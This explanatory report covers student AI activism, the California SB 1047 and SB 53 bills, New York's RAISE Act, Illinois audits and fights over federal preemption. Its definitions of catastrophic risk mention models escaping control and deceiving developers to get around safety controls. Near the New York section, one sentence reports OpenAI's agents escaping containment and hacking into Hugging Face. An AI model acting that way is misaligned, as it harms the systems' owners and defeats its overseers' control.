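University AI safety clubs usually start new members in an introductory reading group, where a few students meet weekly with a facilitator. Students who stay on may read technical papers together or try a small research project. Organizers then point them toward fellowships, graduate study, and jobs in research or policy.

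These clubs aim to influence what their members do after graduation. Their effect is hard to measure because it may take years to appear, and because students who sign up to read about AI risk are already interested in it. Counting the members who later work in the field would therefore exaggerate a club's effect. A fairer test would compare members with similar students who applied but did not get a place.

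### Campaigns over schools' own use of AI

In 2025 and 2026, many students campaigned on AI independently of any national AI organization. Most wanted something from their own school or university, and few succeeded in getting it.

The largest dispute was at California State University, which signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in 2025 to give students and staff an educational version of ChatGPT. The university was cutting jobs at the time. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 1,600 of its students, faculty and alumni had signed a petition against renewing the contract, and that outside supporters brought the total above 3,000. The university renewed it anyway, at $13 million a year for three years. Higher Ed Dive's *How to navigate AI adoption* reports that the contract covers more than 460,000 students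 and 63,000 employees, so the signers from within the system equaled about 0.3 percent of that number.

On October 20, 2026, a few dozen students marched at San Diego State University to demand that the university system cancel its contract with OpenAI. A university spokesperson replied that higher education could not ignore AI and that graduates would need to know how to use it. The students had one strong practical argument. In a 2025 survey by the university system, most students said they used ChatGPT, but the vast majority used the free version instead of the one the university was paying for, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026).

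A petition at Transylvania University in Kentucky drew much wider support. About a third of the university's fewer than 1,000 students asked it to drop $120,000 worth of ChatGPT and Gemini licenses and spend the money on "human-centered" education, according to HeadTopics' *Estudiantes de la Universidad de Transilvania piden frenar la inteligencia artificial*, an aggregated news report. The university replied that professors could adopt, limit or ban AI in their own classes, but that reply did not address the licenses.

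Protests at Georgetown University helped persuade administrators to offer technology-free settings, according to Omni's *Motståndsrörelsen mot AI växer på USA:s universitet*, a Swedish summary of *New York Times* reporting. This is one of the few documented concessions. It was also fairly easy to make, since a university can offer a room or course without technology and keep all its AI contracts.

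Other students objected to particular uses of AI. At Emory University, students and employees asked administrators in April 2026 to remove AI-powered surveillance cameras. A month later, students and faculty at Columbia University protested the use of AI to announce graduates' names. In Texas, Christianna Thomas, a high school senior, works on the issue of AI web filters with Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, which trains students to take part in policymaking. A filter had blocked her research on schools in Communist Cuba. When she asked a nearby district for a list of the sites it banned, staff said this was "physically impossible".

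High school campaigns can be very small. In Long Beach, California, about ten students performed skits at school board meetings and asked the district for a moratorium on AI, according to the Long Beach Post's *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom*. They also surveyed a few dozen students and reported that 91 percent had used AI to cheat or seen someone do so. Because the sample was small and the question combined cheating with witnessing it, the figure is weak evidence of how many students cheat.

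Nearly 200 students walked out of an arts high school in New Haven, Connecticut, in November 2026, after the school made an AI-generated poster to celebrate one of them. The school held an assembly that day, and students said nobody had told them that the speaker worked on AI development for the organization that runs the school. The principal later wrote that she supported students' right to express their opinions but would mark those who left as absent, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026).

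There is less evidence from outside the United States. HeadTopics reports that opponents of AI have published manifestos on campuses in Sydney and Paris as well as in California. They ask universities not to partner with AI companies, require professors to use generative AI, or mark down students who refuse assignments that need a chatbot.

### The October 2026 walkouts

The nationwide walkouts on October 20, 2026, came closest to testing the idea that public anger favors grassroots work. Organizers demanded a freeze on AI development until the public had a say in it, along with a share of its economic benefits and protection against catastrophic risks. They expected students from more than 50 campuses to take part, according to Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. Afterward, the Italian news report *Prima "compagno di studi",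 oggi nemico*, from TGCOM24, put turnout at thousands of students in cities across 31 states.

Students added their own concerns to the common demand. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that students there talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. The organizer at the Colorado School of Mines, a senior in environmental engineering, was worried about the climate, cheating, and classmates who had spent four years learning to code. The organizer in downtown Denver called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. This range of concerns probably helped turnout, but it also made it harder for legislators to know what would satisfy the protesters.

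Students filled the walkouts, but the organization behind them was probably not youth-led. The national sponsor, Irreplaceable, launched on August 28, 2026, less than eight weeks before the walkouts, with veterans of climate groups such as the Sunrise Movement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. It also reports that one of the group's strategists works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, and that the group does not name its donors. The students' anger was no less real for this, but it suggests that the campaign's speed owed a lot to money and experience that Encode's chapters never had.

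In Boston, the protesters took their demands to the State House, where the president of the state teachers' union joined them, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). TGCOM24 argues that student pressure is starting to influence politicians, citing state bills on AI in education and AI literacy. Those bills are weak evidence of that, because requiring schools to teach students about AI is very different from freezing its development.

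## Two California bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 and 2025, Encode co-sponsored two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047 and SB 53. Both allowed companies to keep building frontier AI as long as they planned for catastrophic risks, a much smaller demand than the freeze on AI development that the organizers of the 2026 walkouts later called for. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

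### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener took up the subject before he had any sponsors. In August 2024 Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and now Encode's general counsel, told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had become interested through conversations in San Francisco and had put out a bill that stated only his intentions. Wiener then looked for organizations to help turn it into detailed legislation, and found the Action Fund, Encode Justice (as Encode was still called) and Economic Security California Action, an economic advocacy group. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, names the same three as co-sponsors.

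The bill dealt with three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and AI systems that cause damage on their own while evading human control. Calvin said the list came from President Biden's executive order on AI.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) for $10 million or more. According to 80,000 Hours, no existing model met these conditions that August.

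Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

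SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, set auditing standards and update the definition of a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which compares the two bills. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

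Under the liability rule, the attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules if its model then caused serious harm. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. Calvin argued that the rule added less to existing law than critics thought, because everyone already has a legal duty to take reasonable care and software companies are not generally exempt.

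Under SB 1047, anyone who spent $10 million or more fine-tuning a model would have become responsible for the result. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible. This would have mattered most to companies such as Meta that release models for anyone to modify, since they might have been held responsible for changes that strangers made cheaply.

### Supporters, opponents and amendments

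The Senate first passed SB 1047 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer, even as Wiener amended the bill to address some complaints. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9 the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

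Calvin described the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as probably the loudest opponent, with Google and the trade association TechNet working against the bill more quietly. CalMatters (2024) reported Meta's claim that the bill would "stifle AI development in California" and break with the state's tradition of open-source innovation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed many of the risks as science fiction. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote a letter against the bill, which Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi cited when she also opposed it. According to Calvin, Pelosi thought it was too early to legislate such rules and wanted the federal government to do it. Calvin replied that California had acted on data privacy and green energy when Congress was deadlocked.

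Some critics misdescribed the bill. Calvin said Li's letter applied the shutdown rule to open-source models, which the bill exempted from that rule. Other critics warned that startup founders could go to prison for perjury, but that penalty covered only deliberate lies in documents the bill required, and Wiener had removed it by August. Calvin was defending his own work, but readers can check both points against the bill.

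Wiener said he only wanted to put into law the safety testing that companies had already promised to Biden and other world leaders. Calvin thought the bill's fierce opponents cared less about its details than about the chance that other states would copy California. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws of their own.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was neutral on SB 1047 at first and offered to support it if it was changed. It objected in particular to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, because it doubted California could find enough money and technical talent for it. Many of its requests were adopted, and the final bill had a board within an existing agency instead of the division. Anthropic then said the bill was good on balance.

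After the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) gave their own count of the coalition in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They listed over 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, over 180 artists, over 100 "youth leaders" and several large unions. They also said that more than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

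### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating such risks. He objected, first, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Second, he said it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model because it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. Third, he said it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

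Wiener replied that the governor was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called the complaint about evidence "patently absurd", given who had helped write the bill, and said he would have welcomed the governor's comments in time to make changes.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts doubt on his first objection. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small developers have fewer duties than they would have had under SB 1047. It also takes no more account of how people use a model. But it sets almost no technical standards, and it draws on a report by experts he chose. This suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's strictness and its lack of backing from his own experts than to its focus on large models.

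### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that his administration had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Li, whose letter had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

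Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust but verify," under which companies would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. It also favored independent evaluation of companies' safety practices, but did not endorse any bill. The report compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

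The Senate had already passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on May 28. The Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), so the Senate's unanimous vote is not evidence of support for the final law. In a letter supporting the bill, its sponsors and their allies matched each of its main parts to the working group's recommendations. The final law also cites the group's "sound principles" in its opening section.

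Opponents also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed out that it warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. Newsom had made a similar argument against SB 1047, but he still signed SB 53.

### What SB 53 requires

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

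Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

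Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In it, the company must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it prevents the theft of unreleased models, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any major change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

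Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

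The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public even if no rule is broken, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

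Only the attorney general can enforce the publication and reporting rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company in the top group. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking its own framework. If a company followed a weak framework and its model still caused a disaster, it might owe nothing under SB 53, though people could still sue under other laws.

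| Element | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Kept |
| Financial threshold | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in company revenue, for the main duties | Replaced |
| Safety plan | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published framework; the company chooses its own standards | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Kept, with changes |
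| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes, if the state funds it | Kept |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | Dropped |
| State board for frontier models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Checks on cluster customers | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes, confidential | Added |

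### What changed between July and September 2025

SB 53 lost several of its stronger parts in its last two months. The Assembly committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version that required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. That version also protected contractors as well as employees, and committee amendments applied it to developers with over $100 million in revenue.

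By September, the bill no longer included the audits or the protection for contractors, its revenue threshold was five times higher, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. It also no longer let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. But one change widened the bill's scope by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

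Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the sponsors had to negotiate away the audits, which she considered very central to the original bill. She believes the final text was probably the strongest that could have passed and that Newsom would have signed at the time. Her claim is hard to test, but the audits had better backing than most of the provisions the sponsors gave up, because the governor's own experts had stressed independent evaluation. Illinois legislators also passed an audit requirement the following year.

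Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with AI audits. It is unclear whether Encode was involved with either. Revanur cited Illinois when she explained how audits had returned after SB 53.

### Did Encode save the rules on internal use?

Encode's most specific claim comes from Revanur, who credits its negotiators with ensuring, despite industry pressure, that SB 53 still covered models that companies use internally before releasing them or without ever releasing them.

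The July version required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the final law, they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot see the summaries. The requirement was weakened but not removed, which fits Revanur's account of a fight over it.

The opponents' letter partly supports her. In the published part, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies called reports every three months "unnecessary" and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them, but they did not ask legislators to delete the rule. They may have asked for that in private.

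However, Encode was not the rule's only defender. The working group had called for oversight of "internal testing and safety controls", and the sponsors' coalition letter, from the Secure AI Project, cited the group's recommendation on internal use. The Assembly committee's September analysis called the summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The committee named Encode as a sponsor but did not say who had kept the rule in the bill.

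Encode may still have been the group that held out when others would have compromised. The best independent evidence would come from another participant in the talks. Seve Christian, the bill's lead staffer, is an obvious witness but now works for Encode.

Revanur also slightly overstated the rule by describing it as a secure channel for lab employees to warn the state about internal models. Companies, not employees, submit the confidential summaries. Employees who want to warn the state have separate whistleblower protections, which also cover dangers from released models.

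### What the students did

The surviving evidence of student involvement is mostly names on lists. The sponsors counted more than 100 youth leaders among the supporters of SB 1047. After the veto, Sunny Gandhi, then Encode's vice president of political affairs, said the bill had "energized youth leaders across the country", and Wiener named "youth activists" among the groups that had started speaking out. Neither mentioned students changing a vote or writing any of the bill's clauses.

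The Assembly committee listed the Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us, the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project as supporters of SB 53. The list may overstate the bill's support, because it has separate entries for "Encode", "Encode AI Corporation" and "Encode Justice".

Revanur's examples of Encode's work on SB 1047 are recruiting labor unions and Hollywood actors, and coordinating letters of support. Staff can do that work without a network of students, though youth groups' names made the coalition look broader. Lawyers and policy specialists did much of the drafting and negotiation. Calvin and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund provided some of that expertise on SB 1047.

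Young people still had a real part in the decisions. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Gandhi, who was in his early twenties, in a press release on one of SB 1047's floor votes. But Gandhi was a senior officer of a sponsoring organization, which gave him much more access than a chapter volunteer had.

### Would California have passed SB 53 without Encode?

The skeptic's case, which Revanur has called fair, is that SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 and that people had become more worried about AI after the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. She told 80,000 Hours that legislators in Sacramento were already anxious and that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

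SB 53 clearly benefited from its weaker text. Anthropic endorsed it, saying the bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still wanted changes but thanked Wiener for his improvements. OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition, although Revanur says it kept lobbying against the bill and, during the final talks, subpoenaed Encode in a separate lawsuit.

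There is less evidence that SB 53 succeeded because legislators had become more worried about AI. Senators approved the final SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and the final SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. If they had become much more worried, SB 53 should have won by a wider margin, since it was the milder bill. Support in the Assembly grew from 48 votes to 59, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, but a milder bill might have gained those votes in any year. The Legislature was already willing to regulate frontier AI in 2024, but the governor vetoed SB 1047.

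This supports Revanur's reply that SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. She says the first campaign built a coalition, made legislators familiar with the idea and brought the issue to the attention of Newsom, who remarked that the bill had created its own weather system. The most important link between the bills is easy to document. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 already protected whistleblowers, and the Assembly added the other two measures after the report came out. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no working group, or at least not the same one at that time.

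It is much harder to say how much of this Encode caused. Wiener had chosen the subject and released his first version before he contacted the sponsors, and he was deeply involved in the details throughout, according to Calvin. Each bill also had two other sponsors. Without Encode, Wiener would very likely have gone ahead with them, and the result might have differed in a few clauses. Encode's strongest claim to influence is therefore over a clause such as the one on internal use, where a single determined negotiator could have made a difference.

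It is also possible that SB 1047 delayed a disclosure law by a year. Newsom might have signed a modest disclosure bill in 2024 if Wiener had offered him one. But no expert report existed then to support such a bill, and companies had less reason to accept it as a compromise.

### SB 53 in its first year

The Office of the Governor of California presented SB 53 as good for both innovation and public safety in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

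The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Revanur acknowledges that it may not have changed companies' behavior much at first, because many were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. It did add a penalty for companies that abandon or break their published plans. Revanur places more value on the "regulatory capacity" that California is building, which the state could use if AI advances quickly and Congress does nothing.

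That capacity depends on money and staff. The state Department of Justice said it would need eight people and about $2 million a year to carry out an earlier version of SB 53, and that it could not absorb the cost. Revanur says state governments often have less expertise than the federal government and weaker protection for the sensitive information they receive. She says Encode is now working on how California carries out the law, including whether the responsible offices hire experts.

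Under SB 53, the public can read companies' frameworks and their reports on new models, but incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from the state's public records law. Beginning on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must produce yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, with figures combined and names removed. The public may therefore learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies had them.

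## New York, Illinois and the fight over federal preemption

New York legislators passed their own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded them to rewrite it along the lines of the California law. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds outside audits. Republican leaders in Washington kept trying to block state AI laws altogether, known as preemption, and Encode put much of its effort into stopping preemption.

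### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul's changes

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, and New York's legislature passed it on June 12, 2025. That version would have required large developers to publish safety plans and banned the release of models that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). The AI Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that developers could not foresee every harmful use of their products. The group predicted that companies would stop offering their most advanced models in New York.

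Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, suggest that another likely reason for the changes was that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. The legislature then passed a second bill that repealed and replaced the original text. Hochul signed that bill on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

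The new text copies much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing and revenue ($500 million). It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It also drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version set fines at 5 percent of computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, according to AEI, a free-market think tank.

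New York is still stricter than California in a few ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours start when the company concludes that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write new regulations. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, according to the New York State Senate's published text. The office should help with the shortage of money and expertise that Encode worries about in state enforcement.

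But the 72-hour rule covers few events, because New York also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform. An attack like that would count as an incident only if it caused death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if a model had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk.

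### What Encode and students did in Albany

New York reserves the title of co-sponsor for legislators, so Encode was not a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, though it is sometimes called one. The official announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), names Gounardes and Bores, and Encode doesn't claim the role. Revanur's interviewer at 80,000 Hours may have added to the confusion by treating the California and New York laws as similar achievements for Encode.

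Encode supported the bill publicly. When it passed, Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, told IAPP that legislators had chosen to protect New Yorkers before AI harms arrived. Encode may also have advised Bores or Gounardes in private. Revanur says the work in New York was easier because California had gone first. As in California, Encode is now working on how New York carries out the law.

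Students and parents were most visible in December 2025, when Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill. Two students, Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, wrote in the *Buffalo News* that AI companies should be held to the same standards of accountability as students. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push* (2025). Two adult-run groups, the Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether, organized the parents' letter. Hochul signed the bill, but with changes.

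### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois legislators passed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in spring 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker later signed it. The law requires the largest frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The sponsors of SB 53 had dropped a similar requirement. OpenAI opposed audits at that time but supported the Illinois bill.

The auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework. They do not judge whether the framework is good enough, according to *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Transformer newsletter article on federal legislation. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, but an audit still makes it harder to publish an impressive plan and then ignore it.

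Encode says it helped pass SB 315 and that its staff appeared beside Pritzker at the signing. That shows a good relationship with the governor's office, but not who wrote the audit requirement. Kashyap Rajesh, a former Encode volunteer who led its Illinois chapter and is now a member of Design It For Us, wrote an opinion column asking legislators to make powerful AI companies "let someone check their safety work". Rajesh, then 19, argued that his generation would live with the results of AI longer than anyone else.

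Revanur sees each of the three laws as a step toward a stronger one, because governors feel safer going further once another governor has taken credit for an AI law and survived the lobbying. Illinois fits this account, but New York fits it only partly, since Hochul used SB 53 as a reason to weaken a stronger bill. One state's law can therefore set a maximum for the next state as well as a minimum.

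### The ten-year moratorium and later attempts

All three laws depend on Congress letting states regulate AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate version would have made states choose between federal broadband money and their AI laws, according to Common Sense Media. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

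Supporters of preemption soon tried again. Two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, describe most of the attempts in the table.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the tax and spending bill | Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | Ban on state AI rules in the annual defense bill | Failed |
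| December 2025 | Executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money | In effect, but cannot repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law by late November |
| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft, with a three-year freeze on some state laws | Authors split it into several bills |
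| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules override some state AI laws | Commission asked for public comments |

In March 2026, Republican leaders also considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This would have forced child safety groups to choose between a federal law they wanted and the state laws they already had.

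The White House also worked directly against state bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the administration told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia still won a primary four months later, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting Republican state senator.

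### How opponents of preemption stayed together

Two youth-led groups, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, helped lead a letter about the moratorium from 77 organizations to congressional leaders on May 21, 2025. They led it with two adult-run groups, Common Sense Media and Fairplay. Encode and Common Sense Media (2025) each named these four groups as the letter's leaders. By June 28, the four had more than 140 organizations behind a letter to the Senate, according to Encode (2025).

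The wider coalition against preemption was more unusual. Revanur describes social conservatives who think AI companies are "gambling away the human spirit", mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning. Safety advocates joined them because preemption threatened the frontier AI laws. The groups disagreed about a great deal, but each had or wanted at least one state law that broad preemption would block.

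Encode's home page claims that it "built and still run[s]" this coalition. In her interview, Revanur made a smaller claim, that Encode had contributed alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. She said Billen leads a monthly call for hundreds of allies, and when a partner objects to a line in a bill, Encode's staff call to explain it. When a partner wants Encode to support a child safety bill, Nathan Calvin checks it for conflicts with free speech, and Encode has limits on what it will back. Revanur thinks that by the third fight over preemption, partners trusted Encode enough to give it the benefit of the doubt.

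Revanur also concedes that it is much easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. A broad coalition may have to soften its demands to pass a law, but here its members only had to agree to oppose preemption. The other side had the harder job of agreeing on what should replace the state laws, and according to Revanur, industry groups, trade associations and the White House could not do so.

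The coalition's influence is difficult to measure. Many Republicans probably joined the 99 to 1 majority once they knew the moratorium would lose, since their leaders tried to revive it within months. State officials also had their own reasons to resist. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. Republicans who dislike federal power might have opposed preemption without Encode's encouragement. The coalition's most plausible contribution was to show them early that parents, performers and religious conservatives would support them.

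### The case for a single national law

The technology industry mainly argues that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. At a December 2026 panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance costs too much (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

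The number of bills gives this argument some force. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate is much less convincing, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and CCIA chose the assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

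The argument about small firms is weak against frontier AI laws. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to the largest developers. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model isn't covered by either law. The argument is stronger against broad laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which may apply to thousands of businesses.

In frontier AI law, too, Phillips-Robins and Singer found little sign of a patchwork in February 2026. New York's law had moved so close to California's that complying with both took developers little extra work. Illinois has since weakened that point by requiring audits, although a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest rule in each area. That would be harder if two states set conflicting requirements.

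Supporters of preemption also cite competition with China. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by technology investors, says a national framework would help ensure that "America wins the race against China". But any costly rule could slow American companies, whether a state or Congress wrote it. Concern about China therefore supports light regulation more than national regulation, unless most of the delay comes from differences between state laws.

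### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included concessions to safety advocates in return for preemption.

The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, which goes well beyond SB 315. An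 aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

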